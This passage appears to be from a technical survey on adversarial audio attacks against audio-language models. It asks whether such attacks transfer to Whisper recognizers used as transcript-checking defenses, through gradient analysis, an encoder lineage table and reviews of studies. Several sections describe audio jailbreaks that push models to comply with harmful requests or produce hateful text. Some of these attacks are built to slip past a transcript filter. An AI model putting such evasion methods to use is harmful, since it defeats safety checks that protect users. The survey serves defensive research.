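where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two scores. Call these the input gradients. If the perturbation's length $\|\delta\|_2$ may not exceed $\epsilon$, the best choice against the language model points along its input gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{J^{\top} g_a}{\|J^{\top} g_a\|_2}$$

Now play the same clip to Whisper. To first order, its score rises by

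$$\Delta s_b = \delta^{\top} J^{\top} g_b = \epsilon\,\|J^{\top} g_b\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two input gradients. An attacker with full access to Whisper could raise the score by at most $\epsilon\,\|J^{\top} g_b\|_2$. The transferred perturbation therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of what a direct attack would. If the cosine is zero, the perturbation has no first-order effect on Whisper's score, and if it is negative, the score falls.

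Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for any pair of classifiers, without assuming a shared encoder. In their experiments on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and detecting Android malware, attacks transferred better when the source model's gradients were better aligned with those of the receiving model. The formula changes slightly for a limit on maximum amplitude, like the one Ziv and colleagues used, but alignment still matters.

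Writing the cosine out shows what sharing an encoder contributes:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_a^{\top} J J^{\top} g_b}{\|J^{\top} g_a\|_2\,\|J^{\top} g_b\|_2}$$

The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ gives more weight to features that change a lot when the sound changes slightly. If only a few features are this sensitive, both input gradients come mostly from them. The language model and Whisper's decoder can then have different gradients for the other features without much effect on transfer.

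### A small worked example

Imagine a recording with two samples and an encoder with two output features. The encoder responds three times as strongly in the first feature as in the second:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_a = (1,\ 0.2), \qquad g_b = (0.5,\ -1)$$

The language model's score depends almost entirely on the first feature. Whisper's score depends twice as much on the second as on the first, and there the two scores pull in opposite directions. The cosine between the output-side gradients is

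$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{1.04}\,\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 0.26$$

An attacker who could edit the encoder's output directly would get little transfer. But the attacker works on the waveform, where the input gradients are $(3,\ 0.2)$ and $(1.5,\ -1)$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{3 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{9.04}\,\sqrt{3.25}} \approx 0.79$$

The encoder amplifies the feature on which the two scores agree, so the perturbation achieves 79% of what a direct attack on Whisper would.

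If we next replace Whisper's encoder with one that is more sensitive in the second feature and keep its decoder, the recognizer's input gradient becomes $(0.5,\ -3)$. The language model's is still $(3,\ 0.2)$, so the cosine between them falls to 0.10.

| | Recognizer with the same encoder, diag(3, 1) | Recognizer with another encoder, diag(1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output-side gradient | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
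| Input gradient | (1.5, −1) | (0.5, −3) |
| Cosine with the language model's input gradient | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Rise in score from a direct attack | 1.80ε | 3.04ε |
| Rise in score from the transferred attack | 1.43ε | 0.30ε |

The second recognizer is easier to attack directly because its input gradient is larger. But the transferred perturbation affects it only about a fifth as much, because it is sensitive mainly to changes in a direction where the perturbation is small.

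A shared encoder can raise transfer, as these numbers show, but it doesn't always. With the same $J$ but $g_a = (1,\ 2)$ and $g_b = (-0.5,\ 2)$, the output-side gradients have a cosine of 0.76, while the input gradients have a cosine of −0.06, because the encoder amplifies the feature on which the output-side gradients have opposite signs. Sharing helps when the language model's and the decoder's gradients have the same sign on the features that the encoder amplifies most.

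Such agreement is plausible if the attacker wants the audio-language model to receive particular words, because both networks learned to produce text from Whisper-type vectors and both need the features that distinguish one word from another. It is less plausible if the attacker wants the model to comply with a request, because transcription doesn't involve compliance.

The example also assumes that "the first feature" means the same thing in both encoders, but the features of two separately trained encoders may not correspond. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two networks that compute the same function but store their internal features in different coordinates, one a random rotation of the other. If an attacker adds the same vector to the internal features of both, and it harms the first network, it has a 50% chance of harming the second.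 The average size of its effect on the second, helpful or harmful, also shrinks as the number of features grows. For 1,280 features, the length of one vector in the largest Whisper encoders, the paper's formula gives about 2% of its effect on the first.

That result concerns vectors added inside a network, whereas an audio attacker changes the sound. In Gupta and colleagues' model, a change to the input affects both networks equally because they compute the same function. A recognizer with unrelated weights therefore isn't immune in principle, but it lacks a shared encoder's guarantee that reaching a target in one vector space means reaching it in the other.

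The same study gives some reason to think that much of this guarantee survives further training. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of one Llama language model, most of them fine-tuned (trained further on other data). The average cosine similarity between their internal features stayed above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models that different developers had trained independently. Attacks on one version's internal features consistently worked on the others. Qwen2-Audio's encoder might likewise have stayed close to Whisper's. But the Llama versions were fine-tuned for at most 800 steps, and Qwen2-Audio's three-stage training was presumably much longer.

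### Limits of the first-order account

Real attacks take many steps, and the gradients change after each one, so an angle measured on the clean recording may be a poor guide to the finished perturbation. *S⁴ST* (2024) studied attacks that push an image classifier toward a chosen label. With plain gradient steps, the source model soon gave that label a probability near 1, while its internal features for the altered image grew less like those of other models. The attack had overfitted to the source model and transferred poorly.

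If both systems use an identical encoder, they compute the same features $h$ from the same clip, however many steps the attack has run, so only the networks after the encoder can respond differently. An end-to-end attack may still overfit to details of one language model that have no equivalent in Whisper's decoder. An encoder-only attack avoids this because it doesn't use a language model.

Encoders are also nonlinear, so linear approximations become less accurate as the perturbation grows. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) apply the same approximation to Whisper and recognizers fine-tuned from it, and argue that it suffices at 27 dB. But they study only attacks that cause errors, not ones that produce chosen text. The argument based on matching a spoken command doesn't depend on this approximation, because identical encoder outputs give identical transcripts however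 large the perturbation is.

Demontis and colleagues identify two influences on transfer besides alignment. One is the size of the receiving model's input gradient. The other is how much the source model's loss would vary if it were trained on a different sample of data. A loss that varies a lot can lead the attack to a solution that exists only in the source model.

The most important limit when interpreting transcripts is that a perturbation can raise a phrase's score without making the recognizer output it. Suppose a transferred perturbation raises the log-probability of "Unlock the door" in Whisper's decoder from −20 to −8. This makes the phrase more than 160,000 times as probable, but its probability is still only about 0.03%, so Whisper will almost certainly write something else. A decoder that picks the most probable token at each step will output the exact phrase only if each token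 in the phrase is more probable than every alternative.

Garbling requires much less, only a large enough drop in the probability of the correct transcript, whatever replaces it. So $g_b$ depends on the attacker's goal. There is one vector for lowering the probability of the correct words, another for raising the probability of the attacker's words, and another for ending the transcript immediately. A perturbation can align well with one of these and not with the others.

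Making an attack stronger than the source model requires can help it produce a chosen output on another model. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks transfer better when they continue past the point where they first fool the source model. Suppose the transferred attack has 79% of the effect of a direct one, as in the example, and the chosen phrase appears only at 90%. The attack fails at its original size, but would succeed if it were about 14% larger, under the straight-line approximation.

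Research on images fits this difference between damage and control. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) conclude that perturbations act mainly through the vision encoder, even when attackers optimize them through the language model too. One reason to believe this is that training the rest of the model on attacked images, while the encoder remained fragile, made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. Replacing the encoder with a robust one worked much better. Similarly, *SoundBreak* (2026) found that in models that process sound, video and text, attacks on the audio encoder's output worked better than attacks on the final answer, though they were specific to the encoder.

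But image jailbreaks, which must elicit a particular kind of answer, had hardly transferred in earlier experiments on one family of similarly built vision-language models, even when researchers optimized a single image on eight of them at once. Gupta and colleagues trace this to the adapters between the vision encoders and the language models. No two models they compared represented images similarly after the adapter. When they optimized the adapter's output directly instead of the image, the jailbreaks did transfer.

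An audio-language model such as Voxtral also has an adapter, which Whisper lacks. The adapter helps determine $g_a$, so an end-to-end attack on Voxtral could exploit features of the encoder's output that matter only because of how the adapter combines them. Whisper might then mistranscribe the speaker's words without outputting any of the attacker's.

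## Which audio-language models inherit Whisper's encoder

The argument for targeted transfer is strongest when the audio-language model and the transcriber have identical encoder weights. A developer who says a model uses "a Whisper encoder" may have kept Whisper's weights frozen, trained them further, rounded the encoder's output to a codebook, or added a second encoder. Whisper encoders also differ from one another, because OpenAI trained each model size separately and released three versions of the largest.

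### Frozen and further-trained encoders

LLaMA-Omni, a speech assistant built on a Llama language model, keeps the encoder of Whisper large-v3 frozen. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which a frozen Whisper-small encoder feeds a language model called DiffusionGemma. The developers first tried feeding short pieces of the waveform to the language model without an encoder, but it wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording, with a word error rate of about 94%. Reusing Whisper's encoder fixed this with far less training than they would otherwise have needed.

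Alibaba took the other approach. For its first model, described in *Qwen-Audio* (2023), it started from Whisper large-v2 and trained the encoder further. It did the same with large-v3 for Qwen2-Audio. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the next model's encoder as coming from Qwen2-Audio in one passage and from Whisper large-v3 in another. It descends from large-v3 either way, but in the first case it has had an extra round of training. Alibaba also restricted this encoder's attention to blocks of two seconds, whereas Whisper's covers the whole 30-second chunk, so the two would produce different vectors even with the same weights.

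Voxtral is probably in the same group. *Voxtral* describes freezing the encoder for the first pass over the training data, which suggests that Mistral trained it afterwards.

A frozen encoder keeps the weights it started with, but those may not be Whisper's. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that kept Qwen2-Audio's encoder frozen throughout training. An attack on Qwen2-Audio's encoder alone should therefore produce the same vectors in HyperCLOVA, while Whisper is less closely related to either model. Similarly, several models use AF-Whisper, a version of the large-v3 encoder that the developers of Audio Flamingo 3 trained for general sounds as well as speech. *OmniVinci* (2025) chose it over Qwen2-Audio's encoder after comparing the two, and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) uses it in Audex. These models may be more similar to one another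 than to Whisper.

Some evidence suggests that further training can change an encoder considerably. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) connected different encoders to the same language model, using the same training data each time. On MMAU, a test of audio understanding, the average score was 66.3% with the encoder from Whisper large-v2 and 55.1% with the one from Qwen2.5-Omni. The paper attributes the gap to joint training, which partly adapts an encoder to one language model and makes it work less well with another. Joint training may not account for the whole gap, because Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder also descends from large-v3 and has the two-second attention blocks. The scores also measure how useful an encoder is, which could fall a lot without an equal drop in how well attacks transfer.

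### Codebooks and second encoders

GLM-4-Voice turns speech into discrete tokens with a tokenizer derived from Whisper. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes this tokenizer as a Whisper encoder with a single codebook built into it, producing 12.5 tokens per second. Kimi-Audio uses the same tokens but adds continuous vectors from a Whisper encoder, so its language model also receives detail that the codebook discards.

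*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model that passes only tokens to the language model. The model shortens the Whisper encoder's output by a factor of four, then applies eight codebooks in turn, each encoding what the previous ones left over. This approximates the output more closely than a single codebook would.

Rounding could weaken transfer to Whisper, whose decoder receives the vectors unrounded. A small change might push a vector across the boundary between two codebook entries and give the language model a different token, while barely affecting Whisper's transcript.

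Some models have a second encoder beside Whisper's. SALMONN adds BEATs, which *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) mentions among the attempts to go beyond encoders made for transcription. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) note in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* that WavLLM adds an encoder called WavLM. An end-to-end attack on either model can work partly through the second encoder, which Whisper lacks.

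### Unrelated and undisclosed encoders

In 2025, Alibaba replaced Whisper's encoder with a new one, AuT, trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, according to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 40 million hours for the next model, with transcripts produced by Alibaba's own recognizer, Qwen3-ASR.

Google's Gemma models also do not inherit Whisper's encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the encoder in the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, as based on Google's Universal Speech Model (USM) and similar to the one in Gemma 3n, but with 305 million parameters instead of 680 million. The encoder consists mainly of Conformer layers, which add convolutions to a Transformer layer to pick up local patterns. The 12B model has no audio encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 samples and projects each one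 directly into the language model's input. A similar approach failed with DiffusionGemma, but DiffusionGemma's language model was frozen, whereas Google trained the whole 12B model from scratch this way.

Spark-Audio 1.0, from the Chinese company iFlytek, is a borderline case. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder with the architecture of Whisper large-v3 but weights that iFlytek trained itself. In the first stage of training, the encoder learned to predict codebook labels for masked parts of recordings. iFlytek made the labels by applying a random projection and a random codebook to the vectors of a frozen recognizer based on Whisper large-v3. Because the encoder learned to predict these labels rather than reproduce the recognizer's vectors, there is no particular reason for the two models' features to match.

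Outsiders can't identify the encoder in many commercial models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the one in GPT-4o, and *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) describes Google's Gemini 3 Flash as closed-source. The design of Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder is public, but the model is available only through an online interface, so an attacker can't compute gradients from its weights.

| Model | Date | Audio encoder |
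|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Oct 2023 | Two encoders: Whisper and BEATs |
| Qwen-Audio | Nov 2023 | Whisper large-v2, trained further |
| Qwen2-Audio | Jul 2024 | Whisper large-v3, trained further |
| LLaMA-Omni | Sep 2024 | Whisper large-v3, frozen |
| GLM-4-Voice | Dec 2024 | Discrete tokenizer derived from Whisper |
| Ultravox v0.5 | Feb 2025 | Whisper large-v3-turbo, trained further |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Mar 2025 | Whisper large-v3 lineage, trained further |
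| Phi-4-Multimodal | Mar 2025 | Unrelated (Microsoft's Conformer) |
| Kimi-Audio | Apr 2025 | GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer plus a Whisper encoder |
| Gemma 3n | 2025 | Unrelated (USM design) |
| Voxtral | Jul 2025 | Whisper large-v3, frozen at first, probably trained later |
| Qwen3-Omni | Sep 2025 | Unrelated (AuT) |
| OmniVinci | Oct 2025 | AF-Whisper |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | Jan 2026 | Qwen2-Audio's, frozen |
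| LongCat-Next | Mar 2026 | Discrete tokenizer built on Whisper |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Apr 2026 | Unrelated (AuT) |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Jul 2026 | Unrelated (USM design) |
| Gemma 4 12B | Jul 2026 | None |
| Audex | Jul 2026 | AF-Whisper |
| Spark-Audio 1.0 | Oct 2026 | Whisper's architecture, separate weights |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash | – | Undisclosed |

### Which encoder each transcriber has

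Whisper comes in five main sizes, from tiny to large, and their encoders have between 4 and 32 layers. Whisper medium therefore shares a training method with the encoder that Qwen2-Audio inherited, but no weights. Large-v2 and large-v3 also share a training method but no weights, and they take spectrograms with different numbers of bands. OpenAI's whisper-1, the recognizer available in its Realtime interface, is large-v2, so a developer who checks Voxtral or Qwen2-Audio with it is using a different version of Whisper from the one that supplied their encoders.

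Shortened versions of Whisper share more with the original. Hugging Face's Distil-Whisper copies a Whisper encoder, freezes it, and trains a small new decoder to imitate the original model. The encoder in distil-large-v3 therefore computes the same vectors as the one in large-v3. OpenAI's large-v3-turbo also pairs a full-sized encoder with a short decoder, but OpenAI trained it further after removing decoder layers, so its encoder weights may not exactly match those of large-v3.

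Other developers have built transcribers from Whisper. *BuzzASR* (2026) presents more than 100 recognizers, each adapted from Whisper for a single language and given a new vocabulary. Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe also descends from Whisper, because it is a version of the smaller Voxtral model that Mistral trained only to transcribe. But *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a transcriber whose encoder Mistral trained from scratch, so the Voxtral name doesn't mean that a model inherits Whisper's encoder.

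### How two recognizers can differ

Recognizers can differ in five main ways, which the table illustrates with Whisper large-v3 and several others.

| | Whisper large-v3 | A recognizer that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's | Voxtral Realtime: also 32 encoder layers and 1,280 entries per vector, but trained from random values |
| Architecture | Transformer encoder; decoder attends to the whole chunk | Parakeet: decoder receives one frame at a time |
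| Spectrogram | 128 bands, 25 ms window | A Google recognizer: 128 bands, 32 ms window; wav2vec 2.0: raw waveform, no spectrogram |
| Training data | Internet audio with transcripts | USM: over 12 million hours of YouTube speech in more than 500 languages, mostly without transcripts |
| Training objective | Predict the next token of the transcript | USM-CTC: predict masked speech, then learn to label each frame |

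*Deferred NAM* (2024) describes the Google recognizer with the longer window, and *USM-Lite* (2023) gives the details of USM-CTC. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) scores a piece of text or a blank for every frame and then merges repeats, so it needs no separate decoder. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 learns from unlabeled speech by picking the correct representation of a masked stretch from several candidates. Developers then usually add a CTC output layer. Meta's MMS extends this approach to more than 1,100 languages.

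These differences often occur together because a new architecture generally requires new weights, though new weights can also be trained in an existing architecture. Voxtral Realtime's encoder is unrelated to Whisper's but similar to it, since both take 128 bands and output a vector every 20 milliseconds. However, Voxtral Realtime has to transcribe live, so its encoder uses only present and past sound, while Whisper's also uses sound from after each moment.

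The type of decoder affects how much a recognizer can do with a given encoder. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) froze the encoders of several recognizers and trained the rest on new languages. Qwen3-ASR, whose decoder attends to all of the audio, reached an error rate of 21.0%, compared with 18.2% when everything was trainable. Parakeet stayed at 53.5%, and w2v-BERT, which has only a linear output layer, at 77.6%. Two recognizers could therefore recover different amounts of speech from equally distorted vectors.

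Training data can also link models that share no weights. Kimi-Audio's developers transcribed their English training audio with Whisper large-v3, and Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder was trained on transcripts from Qwen3-ASR. A model trained this way may learn some of the mistakes of the recognizer that produced the transcripts, but this is a much weaker link than sharing that recognizer's encoder.

### Four pairs, from identical encoders to almost nothing in common

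With Whisper large-v3 as the transcriber throughout, the audio-language models can be ordered by how much they share with it.

| Audio-language model | Shared with Whisper large-v3 | Different |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Spectrogram and all encoder weights | Everything after the encoder |
| Qwen2-Audio | Spectrogram settings, encoder architecture and starting weights | Current encoder weights, pooling, language model |
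| Qwen3-Omni | Spectrogram settings and training on transcripts | Encoder weights, attention pattern, most training data |
| Gemma 4 12B | A 16,000-sample-per-second waveform as input | No spectrogram or encoder |

Only the first pair guarantees identical vectors. The second is a realistic combination, and *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu et al., 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 as a defense for Qwen2-Audio. In the third, a perturbation changes the two spectrograms in nearly the same way, but the encoders may respond very differently. Even in the fourth pair, both models learned the same task of turning speech into text.

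### Whether newer models are moving away from Whisper

Some of the largest developers are moving away from Whisper's encoder. Alibaba now trains its own encoders, so Qwen2-Audio, the model in several of the attacks described so far, belongs to an older generation of its models. One reason to switch is live conversation, since Whisper's encoder is designed for complete 30-second chunks. Alibaba designed its AuT encoder to work on windows of one to eight seconds, and Mistral replaced Whisper's design for live transcription.

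But Whisper remains common elsewhere. HyperCLOVA, LongCat-Next and Audex were all released in 2026 with encoders derived from Whisper's. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) gives cost as a reason to keep it, because training Whisper's encoder further on a data mix similar to Alibaba's cost a fraction of what training from scratch would. Whisper is also not clearly worse as a component. In the encoder comparison from *Alignment Is All You Need*, Qwen3-Omni's encoder scored 61.2%, about five points below Whisper large-v2.

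An audio-language model that doesn't use Whisper's encoder can still share an encoder with a speech recognizer. Alibaba uses the AuT encoder design in both Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-ASR, although the two encoders scored differently in that comparison and so probably have different weights. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes an Arabic recognizer built on Gemma 4's frozen encoder. This recognizer also uses vectors from several intermediate layers, so an attack that imitates a spoken command only in the encoder's final output might not reproduce all the input the recognizer would get from the real command.

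## Attacks on audio-language models tested on separate recognizers

Few researchers have tested adversarial audio built against an audio-language model on a separate speech recognizer. The only error rates found so far are in *SoundBreak*, and they are for audio built against a model without a Whisper encoder. *I am bad* attacked a model with a Whisper encoder and recorded Whisper's output, but it includes only a few transcripts.

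### Whisper under direct attack

If transferred audio fails to fool Whisper, general robustness is unlikely to be the reason. In 2022, Olivier and Raj used Whisper's own gradients to try to make it transcribe 17 audiobook clips as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The largest model did so for 14 clips, and the other models for between 9 and 17. The average signal-to-noise ratio was between 35 and 41 dB for six of the nine models. The three largest multilingual models needed more noise, with averages between 26.6 and 32.0 dB. The first token was especially hard to control, so Olivier and Raj doubled its weight in the loss. An attack that transfers to Whisper would have to get that token right without using Whisper's gradients.

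Olivier and Raj also attacked a SpeechBrain recognizer that was trained only on audiobook readings and is somewhat smaller than Whisper small. The SpeechBrain model's word error rate was 89.1% under white noise as strong as the speech, compared with 52.0% for Whisper small. The two models' error rates were almost the same under adversarial perturbations at 35 dB, at 75.9% and 75.4%. Whisper's huge training set had made it much better with ordinary noise but no better against untargeted attacks.

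Multilingual versions of Whisper are also vulnerable because they predict the language before transcribing. Olivier and Raj computed one universal perturbation, at about 40 dB, that pushed this prediction toward Serbian. It raised the medium-sized model's error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

### What SoundBreak found on Whisper

*SoundBreak* used six objectives to compute audio perturbations against VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos from their pictures and sound. One objective lowers the probability of the correct answer. Another makes the audio encoder's output for the altered sound point away from its output for the original. Three change the language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input counts. Of these, one reduces attention to the video, one increases attention to the audio, and one makes the attention pattern random.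 The sixth pushes the language model's internal states away from their usual values. A seventh run combined all six objectives.

Each run started from a recording of ringing bells and produced a single 10-second perturbation, which was repeated for longer clips. The researchers added these perturbations to audiobook readings and transcribed the results with Whisper large-v2. For each perturbation, the table gives the share of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers it changed, its signal-to-noise ratio, and the increase in Whisper's word error rate.

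| Objective | Correct answers changed on VideoLLaMA2 | Signal-to-noise ratio | Increase in Whisper's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the correct answer's probability | 10.3% | −11.5 dB | 97.2 points |
| Change the encoder's output | 89.1% | −1.8 dB | 95.9 points |
| All six combined | 96.0% | −6.2 dB | 49.1 points |
| Less attention to video | 18.7% | −1.0 dB | 10.0 points |
| Random attention | 17.2% | 0.1 dB | 6.2 points |
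| More attention to audio | 56.2% | 0.3 dB | 4.7 points |
| Change internal states | 15.1% | 0.6 dB | 3.6 points |

*SoundBreak* reports attack success rates on Whisper of 98.20% for the first objective and 97.38% for the second. But the perturbations were extremely loud, and a recognizer can fail at such levels simply because it can no longer make out the speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −11.5 dB, the added sound has about 14 times the energy of the original recording, and at −1.8 dB it has 1.5 times. (The paper uses a version of this ratio that ignores differences in overall volume.) The amplitude limits ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, the largest value a sample can have, whereas Ziv and colleagues allowed 0.02.

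The first row is the clearest sign of this. The perturbation changed only about a tenth of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers but ruined nearly all of Whisper's transcripts. If it exploited a weakness the two models share, it should have done more damage to VideoLLaMA2, the model it was computed on. However, the tasks differ, because VideoLLaMA2 can often answer from the picture, while Whisper has only the sound.

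The two models also share no encoder. VideoLLaMA2 uses BEATs, an encoder for general sounds with no Whisper weights. The appendix doesn't name the source model next to the Whisper results, but VideoLLaMA2 is the only model on which the researchers ran all seven attacks. They also attacked Qwen2.5-Omni, whose encoder is derived from Whisper's, but report no Whisper results for those perturbations.

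### Loudness does not explain everything

*SoundBreak* concludes that speech recognizers respond mainly to the amount of distortion, but its results fit this only roughly. The combined perturbation was louder than the one that targeted the encoder but did about half as much damage. The perturbation that reduced attention to video was within 1 dB of the encoder perturbation but did about a tenth as much damage.

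As a rough comparison, Olivier and Raj found that white noise at 0 dB raised the largest Whisper model's error rate by 31 points. The four quietest perturbations in *SoundBreak*, all within about 1 dB of that level, raised it by only 4 to 10 points, possibly because ringing bells cover less of the speech spectrum than white noise does. The encoder perturbation, at −1.8 dB, raised it three times as much as white noise did.

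That perturbation's energy may have been concentrated in the frequencies that matter most for speech, or the perturbation may have exploited features that BEATs and Whisper both learned. Telling these apart would require a control sound with the same energy and spectrum but no optimization, which the researchers didn't include. They also don't state which recordings they used to measure the signal-to-noise ratios. If they used video soundtracks, the ratios for the audiobook readings could be different.

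The results also don't show which kind of failure occurred. *SoundBreak* doesn't print any transcripts, so an increase of 97 points could mean fluent nonsense or empty transcripts. The attacks had no target text, so they weren't meant to achieve targeted transfer.

### Weak attacks make weak tests of transfer

*SoundBreak* also tested perturbations computed on each of three models on the other two. This table shows the share of correct answers that the perturbations changed when they were optimized to lower the correct answer's probability.

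| Computed on | Played to VideoLLaMA2 | Played to Qwen2.5-Omni | Played to Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

The paper describes this as limited transfer. But the perturbations computed on the two Qwen models changed only about 5% of those models' own answers, so there was almost no effect to transfer. Stronger perturbations were possible, at least for VideoLLaMA2, where other runs with the same objective changed up to 93% of correct answers.

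For the objective that targets the encoder, the researchers measured how much each perturbation changed several encoders' outputs. The table gives cosine similarities, so lower values mean a larger change.

| Encoder receiving the sound | Perturbation from VideoLLaMA2 | From Qwen2.5-Omni | From Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2's | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni's | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
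| Qwen3-Omni's | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANN | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

(PANN, a network that labels everyday sounds, was never a source model, so the rows must be the receiving encoders. The paper's text reads some of the numbers the other way round, but each model's result on its own encoder is the same either way.)

Only the VideoLLaMA2 perturbation clearly affected its own encoder most. The Qwen2.5-Omni perturbation changed its own encoder's output about as much as it changed those of two unrelated encoders. The Qwen3-Omni perturbation had less effect on its own encoder than on any other, and that encoder's output barely changed under any of the three. These differences may reflect how sensitive each encoder is to loud sounds in general. *SoundBreak* presents the table as evidence that encoder attacks don't transfer between architectures, but two of its three attacks were too weak to test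 that.

### What Whisper wrote in "I am bad"

*I am bad* builds its adversarial audio against SALMONN, which has both a Whisper encoder and a BEATs encoder. The researchers altered five recordings so that SALMONN would be more likely to produce any of 66 derogatory sentences. They then played each altered recording to the model along with typed harmful requests.

They also logged a Whisper transcript of the recording throughout the optimization. SALMONN doesn't use Whisper's decoder, so the transcripts probably came from Whisper itself rather than from SALMONN's language model. The transcript of a silent recording supports this, since it was "you", the kind of stray text Whisper can produce when nobody is speaking.

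With no limit on the perturbation, Whisper's transcripts changed substantially. After 100 rounds of optimization, its transcript of a song with the words "Perfect love" began "I'm a bigot man!" After 500 rounds, it transcribed a boy's question, "What is the highest mountain in the world?", as the similar-sounding "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world."

These transcripts fall between garbling and targeted transfer. The attackers chose a hateful theme and Whisper's errors moved toward it, but the attackers didn't choose the exact words. The transcripts are the best evidence so far that an end-to-end attack can put some of the attacker's intent into a Whisper transcript. In a parallel transcript check, such errors would help the defender, because a filter for hateful language might flag them.

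The effect disappeared when the researchers made the perturbations stealthy by limiting their amplitude, confining them to certain frequencies, or playing a short noise before the unaltered recording. Whisper transcribed the original words correctly in every case, while the attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of the harmful requests. Unoptimized random noise succeeded on 8%, so the weakest of these attacks may have had no real effect, but the strongest clearly did.

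The gradient argument predicts this result for an attack on refusals. A filter that checks only the transcript would find an innocent question about mountains. But the harmful request in this experiment was typed, so a filter that also checks typed text could still catch it.

The evidence is suggestive at best because *I am bad* doesn't specify the Whisper release used for the transcripts, report word error rates, or compare the transcripts with those for random noise of the same strength.

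### Attacks that leave the speech intelligible

Dingeto and colleagues didn't test their attack, WhisperInject, on Whisper or any other standalone transcriber. They attacked two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, two sizes of Gemma 3n, and Phi-4-Multimodal. Only the Qwen models have an encoder descended from Whisper's. The attacks used each model's own gradients, and the team left transfer to future work.

The evidence that the carrier stays intelligible comes from six people who were asked whether the clips sounded like "How's the weather today?" and answered yes every time. But they knew from the question which sentence to expect, which makes degraded speech much easier to understand. The clips averaged about 0.70, out of a maximum of 1, on an automatic measure of intelligibility that compares the altered clip with the original.

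Whisper would have to transcribe these clips without that hint. The amplitude limit was 0.2, which would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB on Olivier and Raj's recordings if the perturbation used the whole range. Whisper can usually transcribe clear speech in ordinary noise at that level, so it might well transcribe the question about the weather. A parallel transcript check would then miss the attack, but nobody seems to have tested this.

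Attackers can also try to preserve the transcript. *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) computes two gradients for each frequency band of the spectrogram. One measures how strongly the band affects whether the audio-language model complies, and the other measures how strongly it affects transcription by Whisper large-v3. The attack alters only the bands with the highest ratio of the first to the second. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to looking for directions where the language model's input gradient is large and Whisper's is small.

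The four attacked models, including Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, all have encoders from the Whisper lineage. On average, 88.46% of the attacks succeeded. Altering more bands made transcription worse without reliably making the jailbreak more effective. This suggests that compliance and transcription depend partly on different features of the sound, even when the encoders are closely related.

Wang and colleagues wanted the attack to go unnoticed because their universal perturbation stays on during normal use and would otherwise disrupt ordinary requests. But their carriers are spoken harmful requests, so preserving the words also makes the requests easier for a transcript filter to catch. They report word error rates to measure how usable the attacked models remain, not how a separate transcriber would respond. They also altered the spectrogram directly, whereas a real attacker would have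 to produce a waveform with the same effect.

### The missing experiment

No test has turned up in which researchers compute adversarial audio on a model derived from Whisper, play it to the matching Whisper release alongside suitable noise controls, and count the four outcomes. Such a test would require no new methods. Tests of Whisper as a defense usually report how many attacks still succeed, not what Whisper transcribed.

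It would need several pairs of models, to separate the effect of a shared encoder from everything else.

| Source model | Recognizer | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Whisper large-v3 | Identical encoder weights |
| LLaMA-Omni | distil-large-v3 | The same encoder with a different decoder |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v3 | An encoder that has had further training |
| LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v2 | A similar encoder with separately trained weights |
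| Qwen3-Omni | Whisper large-v3 | A source model with an unrelated encoder |
| All three | Parakeet | A recognizer unrelated to Whisper |

If a shared encoder helps attacks transfer, those built against LLaMA-Omni should fool Whisper large-v3 much more often than large-v2 at the same loudness. Similar success rates would mean the shared weights help little.

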